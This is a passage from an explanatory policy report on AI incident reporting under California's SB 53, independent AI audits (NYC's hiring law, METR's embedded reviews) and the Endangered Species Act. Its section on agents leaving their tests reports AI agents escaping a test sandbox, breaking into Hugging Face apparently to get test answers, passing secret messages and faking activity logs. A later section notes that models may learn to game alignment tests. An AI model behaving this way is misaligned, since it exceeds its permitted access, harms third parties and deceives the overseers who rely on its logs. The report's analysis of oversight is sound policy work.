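- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm

The last change drew less attention than the audits, but it mattered more in 2026. According to the same committee analysis, the reporting system should catch potential harms before they grow into catastrophes. A system limited mostly to actual harm can do little of that because it leaves out most near misses.

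The final vote was 29 to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0, before Wiener added the transparency duties. That vote was evidently unanimous in part because the bill then required little of AI companies.

### What developers must report

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines as any of these:

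- **Weight theft or tampering.** Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys over $1 billion in property, and that involves weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.
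- **Loss of control.** A frontier model gets out of control and causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception clause covers an event that has hurt nobody.

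The duty applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can file reports too, but Cal OES has to review only those from developers.

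A report can be very short. It must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report incidents but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't.

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal problems with unreleased models before anyone gets hurt. But the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that rules of this kind encourage companies to do fewer or weaker assessments.

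The public sees almost none of this because the law exempts both incident reports and internal risk summaries from California's public records act. From January 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so readers may be able to guess the company behind an anonymized incident, which gives officials a reason to leave out details.

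Cal OES has published no count of the reports it has received. Its page for the reporting portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains what people can submit but gives no figures. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### What counts as an incident elsewhere

Arnold and Llerena point out that New York and Illinois copied California's definition word for word. New York gives developers 72 hours to report, instead of California's 15 days. The European Union's AI Act and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, both use broader definitions. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident. Seven of them are mandatory for anyone who uses the framework, but no government has to adopt it.

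| Rules | What counts | Who receives the report | Aim the definition serves best |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Cal OES | Preventing catastrophe |
| New York and Illinois | Same as California | State agencies | Preventing catastrophe |
| EU, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | The European Commission's AI Office | Reducing present harms, with some coverage of catastrophe |
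| OECD framework | Similar harms without the requirement that they be serious. "Hazards" that could plausibly lead to harm form a separate category | Whichever body adopts the framework | Reducing present harms, and comparing countries |

Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm and the teenager dies. The European definition includes deaths that a model causes indirectly, so the chatbot's developer may have to file a report. In California, the developer would not have to report the death unless it had lost control of the model, because one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. A hiring system that rejects applicants because of their race could count as a breach of fundamental rights in Europe, but it would never count under SB 53.

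None of the definitions was written with national competitiveness in mind, and California's serves that goal badly. If a foreign government stole the weights of the best American model and nobody was injured, the developer would not have to tell the state. But the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, calls for developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days.

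California's wording is also hard to apply quickly. Before reporting deception, a company has to decide whether the model deceived anyone, whether the test was designed to elicit the deception, and whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need the report to answer these questions. They would require companies to report unexpected behavior, advanced capabilities in areas like hacking and biology, and security failures, even if no one was hurt.

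### Why a rising count can be good news

The number of reports depends on two things that an official cannot see separately:

reports = incidents × share reported

Suppose 100 incidents happen in one year and developers report 20% of them, so officials see 20 reports. The next year, 60 incidents happen and developers report 50% of them, so officials see 30 reports. Reports have risen by 50% even though incidents have fallen by 40%.

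The same two counts are also consistent with a much worse outcome. If developers still reported only 20% of incidents in the second year, 30 reports would mean 150 incidents. Someone who sees only that reports rose from 20 to 30 can't tell whether AI became safer or more dangerous.

Hospitals underreport incidents too, and researchers have measured this by checking patients' records. Classen and colleagues (2011) had reviewers examine 795 patient records from three American hospitals. The reviewers found 354 adverse events, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four. In a larger study published in 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had reported about 14% of harmful events.

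The reasons for the missing reports are relevant to California. Staff did not report 62% of all the harmful events in the inspector general's study because they didn't think they needed to. Another 25% or so were of a kind that staff usually reported but did not report in that case. Unclear definitions can therefore leave more incidents unreported than deliberate concealment does.

A high count of incident reports may even indicate a well-run hospital. Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) compared English hospitals and found that those that reported more incidents tended to score better on staff surveys about how the hospital handled errors. They found no link between reporting rates and death rates.

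Aviation shows that reports can be useful even if nobody counts them. In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. NASA started a confidential reporting system for near misses in 1976, and a single report to the system can be enough to produce a safety alert.

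NASA warns users not to infer how common a problem is from the number of reports about it. The number of reports it received rose from around 400 a month in the early years to around 8,000 by the late 2010s, even though flying on American airlines became much safer over those decades.

Pilots have a strong incentive to report safety problems to NASA. NASA removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. SB 53 keeps developers' reports confidential but offers no similar protection from penalties, and Cal OES can share the reports with other parts of the government.

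Pilots also work with more concrete rules. Federal regulations list serious incidents that aircraft operators must report at once, such as an in-flight fire or a failure of the flight controls. An AI company could tell whether a model had reached an outside system without permission as easily as a crew can tell whether there was a fire. Judging whether catastrophic risk had materially increased would be much harder.

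### The agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but between July 9 and 13 they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking for the answers to the test. No human had told them to. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 separate actions.

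Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Other incidents became public over the next two months:

| Company | What happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16, and OpenAI identified its models as the source on July 21 |
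| OpenAI | An unreleased model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code | OpenAI disclosed it on July 20 |
| Anthropic | Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations | Anthropic disclosed it on July 30, after reviewing its past tests |
| Meta | AI systems gained unauthorized access to outside systems | Meta disclosed it within days of OpenAI's announcement |
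| OpenAI | Agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it in early September |

None of these incidents triggered SB 53, according to Mission Local and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities about Hugging Face, but the companies' public disclosures were voluntary.

Like the hospital studies, Anthropic's review of its records found incidents that nobody had reported. The company looked only because of what had happened at OpenAI, and KQED notes that silence from other developers doesn't mean they had no incidents. By November, the governor's office was referring to "dozens" of cases in which models had escaped tests and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, yet California's first annual report could show zero incidents for the same year.

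### Did the law really not apply?

On August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could have applied.

Its first condition is that a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July Arnold and Llerena thought this was uncertain, because the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, published an investigation which found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the case for deception considerably stronger than it was when Snow testified.

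The clause also excludes behavior that occurs in a test "designed to elicit" it. KQED takes this to exclude the incident, since it happened during a safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. OpenAI designed the test to see whether its models could hack a set of targets, not whether they would deceive the company or attack a third party.

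Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to meet. They note that the incident caused limited damage and that most improvements in capability raise the potential stakes in some way. Someone who worries about loss of control could answer that hundreds of agents working together without their developer's knowledge is the kind of warning the clause was written for. Legislators could agree on the phrase without settling that dispute, so an emergency management official had to settle it.

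Cal OES does not seem to have changed its position. In September a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This is a reasonable reading of the amended law, and also a sign of how little the law requires. The committee's background paper for the August hearing described the reporting duty as covering death, injury and damage over $1 billion, and did not mention deception.

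Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and its text partly supports him. The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Those incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, even if nobody was hurt. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument as they could under SB 53.

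A duty to report might have changed less in July than its supporters suggest. OpenAI made its public statement 12 days after the intrusion began, within the 15 days that SB 53 allows, and gave more detail than the law's form requires. A broader duty would have mattered more in May, when, by its own account, OpenAI detected irregular activity. A report then could have prompted officials to ask questions before the agents reached Hugging Face, though it is uncertain whether anyone at Cal OES would have read it closely and known what to ask.

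The METR and Redwood investigation could not fill this gap. OpenAI limited it to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the question of what OpenAI knew and when was still open.

### What the evidence changed

On August 22, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wanted the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards". The company had just suffered an embarrassing failure, and it had also paused some work on a new model, Astra, because the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself (Fortune, 2026). Self-interest could also explain the change, since a company that has to pay for stronger safeguards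 anyway loses less if its competitors must pay for them too.

Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret signing the 2024 letter against SB 1047. Khanna still preferred a federal law and wanted a national institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blamed for the incident.

Newsom's office at first defended SB 53 as a law designed for updating. Then, on September 18, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, and LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as a revival of parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include:

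- broader incident reporting
- baseline safety standards set by the state
- independent testing throughout training, development and deployment
- power for the state to order an emergency shutdown
- power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors

Several of these recommendations go further than SB 1047 did. The legislature would still have to turn most of them into law.

New evidence led to proposals for stricter rules, roughly as supporters of an evidence-gathering law had hoped. But that evidence came from the victim of a break-in, voluntary disclosures, journalists, and investigators whom OpenAI had chosen to admit, not from SB 53's incident reports. The Carnegie review still considers SB 53 a critical first step and says that California must now make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Two of the review's writers are in a position to help. One has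 since joined Cal OES, and the other, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's 2025 working group, has joined Anthropic.

The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and served the company with a subpoena by the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued on November 16. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports his claim that a lack of safeguards led to the break-in.

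The lawsuit may help hold OpenAI accountable, but it could also discourage voluntary disclosure. Other companies can see that the developer that published the most about its failures was subpoenaed and then sued, though OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long once Hugging Face had announced the breach. Aviation handles this conflict by protecting pilots who report near misses and investigating accidents separately. A similar rule for AI might protect a developer that reports a model leaving its test environment without harming anyone, but it would not cover a break-in at another company.

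### The European response

The EU defined serious incidents more broadly than California did and had stronger penalties. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine took effect about three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, although the duty to report serious incidents had started a year earlier.

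By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, possibly starting that month. Incident reports to the AI Office are confidential, so the public can't tell whether either company had filed one.

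The companies may have a defense, because some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. That argument is more convincing for an unreleased model than for one already on the market, and the Hugging Face incident involved both an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product. It would also be odd for a safety law to exempt a test that ended inside another company's servers. If the exemption does apply, European law, much like California's, will define harm broadly enough to cover the incident without requiring the companies to report it.

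### The first annual report

Cal OES's first annual report, due in early 2027, will cover a year in which most known incidents fell outside SB 53's definition. If the legislature then adopts the broader reporting that Newsom's advisers recommend, the number of reported incidents will probably jump even if developers have improved their test environments. Officials could separate the two effects by publishing how many of the new reports would have qualified under the old definition. They would also need someone to search a sample of developers' records for unreported incidents, as the hospital researchers did, but SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to do that.

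## Independent audits: a New York hiring law and the 2026 commitments

An auditor's job includes finding incidents that a developer never reported. California's legislature dropped mandatory audits from SB 53 in September 2025. A year later, twenty advocacy groups asked the US Senate to require them, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors. New York City already had an audit requirement for hiring software. Since July 2023, employers there have had to get audits of the software that screens their job applicants, but the city still can't say whether hiring has become fairer.

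### The calculation New York requires

Local Law 144 is aimed at a present harm, discrimination in hiring. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, meaning the share of its applicants whom the tool sends on to the next stage, and then divides:

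impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 160 of the men and 90 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor calculates the same ratio for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex.

American regulators and employers judge such numbers by a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation under federal law, though it doesn't prove discrimination. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no threshold. An employer whose tool scores 0.75, or even 0.3, complies by publishing the figure and can keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

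The law also leaves a good deal to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Even the choice of which applicants to count together can change the result. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's worked example appears to merge data from different positions, and even from different employers. An invented case shows why that matters:

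| | Women advanced | Men advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 120 of 300 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Job B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 45 of 300 (15%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs merged | 130 of 400 (32.5%) | 105 of 400 (26.3%) | 1.00 |

The tool advances a higher share of men than women for both jobs. But most of the women applied for job A, where the tool advances far more people, so women have the higher rate in the merged data. The men's ratio is then 0.81, and the audit shows no group below four-fifths.

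### What 155 students could find

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audit reports and notices as a job seeker would, a few months after the law took effect. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list of mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouse or restaurant work. The list also included employers already known to have posted an audit, which would tend to raise the number of audits found.

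The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

Wright and colleagues found no audit for about 95% of these employers, but they explain why nobody can know how many were breaking the law. Under the city's rules, a tool needs an audit only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors such as a person's judgment. Two employers can therefore use identical software when only one of them needs an audit, and each decides for itself whether it does. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't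 tell whether the employer is violating the law or exempt from it.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, fall below it, and some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the survey began. A lawyer might well advise withholding a bad ratio, because posting it provides evidence for a federal discrimination case, while the city's fine for one violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

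Employers have published more audits since then, and researchers had collected 116 by early November 2024. This larger collection has the same problem if the worst results are missing from it.

### The state checks the city

New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's enforcement of the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The auditors published their findings in December 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They faulted how the city's consumer and worker protection department handled complaints and found its checks on employers inaccurate.

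*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that in one exercise state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the city had found one. It says the auditors also made 13 recommendations. The city promised to adopt most of them. The violations are only potential because a company that has posted nothing may still be exempt.

The students and the state auditors both measured compliance rather than bias. Even if the city adopted every recommendation and published audits rose tenfold, the tools might still reject the same people. An employer can also eliminate algorithmic bias by no longer using an algorithm, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. Whether its applicants are better off depends on the people who now read their résumés, whose decisions the law does not require anyone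 to audit.

A researcher looking for an effect on bias would need at least the same tool's ratios from year to year. Even those are hard to gather, because employers post the reports on their own websites and the city keeps no central collection.

### Twenty groups and one letter

On September 16, 2026, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders about AI legislation. The text is on the website of one of the signers, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They made three demands:

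- The government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should examine advanced models and their development, and audits should be mandatory.
- Federal law should be a floor, so that states can pass stricter rules.

Their main reason was the risk of catastrophe. They wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and pointed to that summer's escaped agents and to whistleblowers. They also complained of broken public trust and products that endanger users, and mentioned national security and the future of American communities. Most of the signers could find their own concern among these reasons.

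| Signer | What it has said elsewhere about its aims | Where the letter meets them |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | The affiliated Center for AI Safety published a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war | The main reason given |
| Common Sense Media | Protects children from harmful media, and in 2025 judged AI companions too risky for anyone under 18 | Products that endanger users |
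| Consumer Reports | Wants products to be safe and buyers informed, and criticized Local Law 144 for falling short of its goals | Independent, transparent evaluation |
| Public Citizen | Defends consumers and the public against corporate power | Standards set by government |
| Institute for Family Studies | Works to strengthen marriage and family life and the well-being of children | The future of American communities |

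The groups that work mainly on children got little from the text directly. It lists extra safety rules for children's chatbots among the measures that "deserve Congress's attention" but leaves them out of the minimum. The demand about state law probably mattered more to them. California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025, and a federal law that overrode state rules could void both that law and SB 53. People worried about extinction and people worried about lonely teenagers would both lose if Congress passed such a law.

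Not every signer has one fixed aim. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they relied on California's law against unfair business practices, a consumer advocate's usual tool, and on company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, the *AI 2027* forecaster, also signed the Senate letter, so his position and a consumer group's had become fairly close on this question.

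The signers did not say who should choose the auditors, what standard the auditors should apply, how often they should return or what should happen when a company fails. Consumer Reports, at least, knew how much these details matter. *New Research*, its article on the New York survey, had reported the researchers' suspicion that employers post favorable audits and withhold the others. The signers may have included the word "transparent" in the letter to prevent a repeat. A binding federal standard would also help, because a company that failed the audit would then be breaking the law, but the signers left the content of that standard to Congress.

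### Six companies promise an auditor

Thirteen days later, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The reasons differed from those in the Senate letter and from one another. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president presented the accord as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, and that the administration was considering whether to make the commitments binding. The accord could therefore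 be seen as a first draft of a law or as a reason not to pass one, depending on whether the reader supported regulation.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published these:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
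| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish. The order of events is also a little strange, because the auditor can be in place a month before the standards, which are the company's own. In New York, the city at least told the auditor what to calculate. Anyone will be able to check on January 1 whether the six companies have hired auditors.

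### A state bill and three federal ones

A more specific proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their models' catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that this put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI. All three companies agreed to have an auditor when they signed the White House accord, but they divided over a legal duty that specified what to assess and how often. The proposed audits would also serve some of the aims and not others, since an evaluator looking for catastrophic risk has no reason to check a hiring tool.

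In Congress there were three major proposals by early December, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws standing. They differ in how much weight an evaluation would carry:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
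- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Government evaluators inside a company fit the wording of the Senate letter, but not quite its intent. They would be independent of the developer but not of a president who wants American companies to win, and the secrecy around the existing federal testing framework suggests that their findings could stay private.

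### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The companies acted without waiting for Congress. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, announced that the company was giving six staff members of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic compared them with the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. It gave up the right to veto their reports but kept the right to make narrow redactions. It explained the arrangement by saying that it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors.

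By then, METR had already spent two months assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The eleven weeks needed to answer this one question give some idea of how much work Massachusetts would be asking for three times a year.

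METR's main result, the doubled pace that the *AI 2027* forecasters used, relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. The estimate of "about twice" is a judgment that takes into account all of these results and evidence that readers can't see.

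METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

People with different aims can accept Anthropic's reason for withholding the details, which is that they might help other developers. A shareholder would want to keep research methods from competitors, and so would an official who worries about China. Someone who fears a race toward uncontrolled self-improvement may not want the methods to spread either, but needs the evidence more than anyone because it bears on how close the danger is.

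A committee of the British Parliament asked for the unredacted report in late November. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 and conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR’s work". White called this a trade-off that the company is still assessing.

Even so, the public learned things it would not have known without METR. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same document, which METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97.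 Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it would still have given readers the wrong impression.

Anthropic made fewer redactions when it had broader rights to make them. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR under older terms that let the company veto the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. However, they had read only the company's internal risk report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. An auditor with deeper access sees more that the company will not want to publish, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company is.

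OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In early December, the arrangement was still too new to judge by its results.

### What would an auditor certify?

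A financial auditor certifies that a company's accounts follow a published set of rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anything similar exists for loss of control. AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks outside evaluators have a valuable role, but worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. In her view, safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgments they can't inspect. Six weeks later, METR's readers were asked to do much the same thing.

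The difficulty depends on what the audit is for:

| Aim | What the auditor might certify | How ready the method is |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing present harms | A hiring tool selects groups at similar rates, or a chatbot responds safely to a child in distress | A formula and a rule of thumb exist for hiring. Chatbots have tests but no agreed pass mark |
| Preventing catastrophe | The risk of losing control of a model is low | No settled method |
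| National competitiveness | Foreign spies could not easily steal the model's weights | Security firms do similar work already, though none can promise that a theft is impossible |

An auditor could more easily certify that a company followed its own safety framework, or that its public statements match its internal ones. METR's work on the August report came close to the second. Both audits would be useful, but a company could pass both with a dangerous model. Under the accord, a company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor for any of these jobs by December 31.

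Somebody has to decide what happens after a bad audit result. New York fines an employer for a missing audit but does nothing about a biased tool. The signers of the Senate letter did not say what should happen, and a voluntary accord carries no legal penalty. Under the congressional proposals, the government could keep a dangerous model off the market.

Without a rule like that, the consequence of an audit may be a correction. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought a survey of how staff used the models was too small and too loosely worded to show much about overall risk. It expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

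A power to block models would raise the stakes of an audit and require someone to define failure. The findings so far are hard to classify as a pass or a fail. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An official who wants to keep the American lead could read that as a pass, while someone who wants to stop in time could read it as a fail.

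## Two older laws with long records: endangered species and criminal sentencing

Most of the agreements described so far are too recent to have much of a record, but two of Sunstein's examples are older. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, and federal courts began using sentencing guidelines in 1987. People supported each for different reasons, and they now have decades of evidence to argue about.

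### Three reasons to save a snail

The Endangered Species Act protects plants and animals that the government lists as endangered or threatened. An endangered species is at risk of dying out across all or much of its range, and a threatened species is likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. Once an animal is listed as endangered, nobody may kill, injure or otherwise harm it without permission.

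Sunstein mentions three reasons for wanting a law that protects endangered species. Some people believe they have duties to species or to nature as such. Others think endangered species help to keep ecosystems stable, and others hope that obscure species will provide medicines. All of them could vote to protect a rare Hawaiian tree snail, but they would judge success differently. The second column below gives an idea of success inferred from each reason.

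| Reason | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Duty to nature | People drive no species to extinction, however obscure it is |
| Stable ecosystems | Each species is numerous and widespread enough to play its part in the wild |
| Medicines | Scientists can still study the species, even if it survives only in a greenhouse |

*Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues, 2019) describes a Hawaiian program for plants with fewer than 50 individuals left. The program has brought 177 species into cultivation, which may be enough for someone who hopes the plants will yield medicines, but someone who cares about ecosystems would want them back in the forest.

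The Act does not require anyone to choose among these reasons. *Marine mammals and sea turtles listed under the U.S. Endangered Species Act* explains that the Act's purposes are to prevent extinction and promote recovery. Supporters with any of the three reasons could accept both purposes, but the two have since become competing measures of the Act's success.

### One list, two verdicts

In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum complained that nearly 97% of the species ever placed on the list were still there. "Success should be measured by species recovery and delisting," he said in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Trump Administration Finalizes Endangered Species Act Regulation Reform* (2026). Seven years earlier, Greenwald and his coauthors at the Center for Biological Diversity, an advocacy group, had reached the opposite verdict, calculating that the Act had saved more than 99%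 of the species under its protection.

Both percentages are consistent with the same record. Greenwald and colleagues checked all 1,747 American species that were or had been on the list, except those the government had listed by mistake or later reclassified.

| Status in 2019 | Species |
|---|---|
| Recovered and off the list | 39 |
| Confirmed extinct, last seen after listing | 4 |
| Possibly extinct, last seen after listing | 22 |
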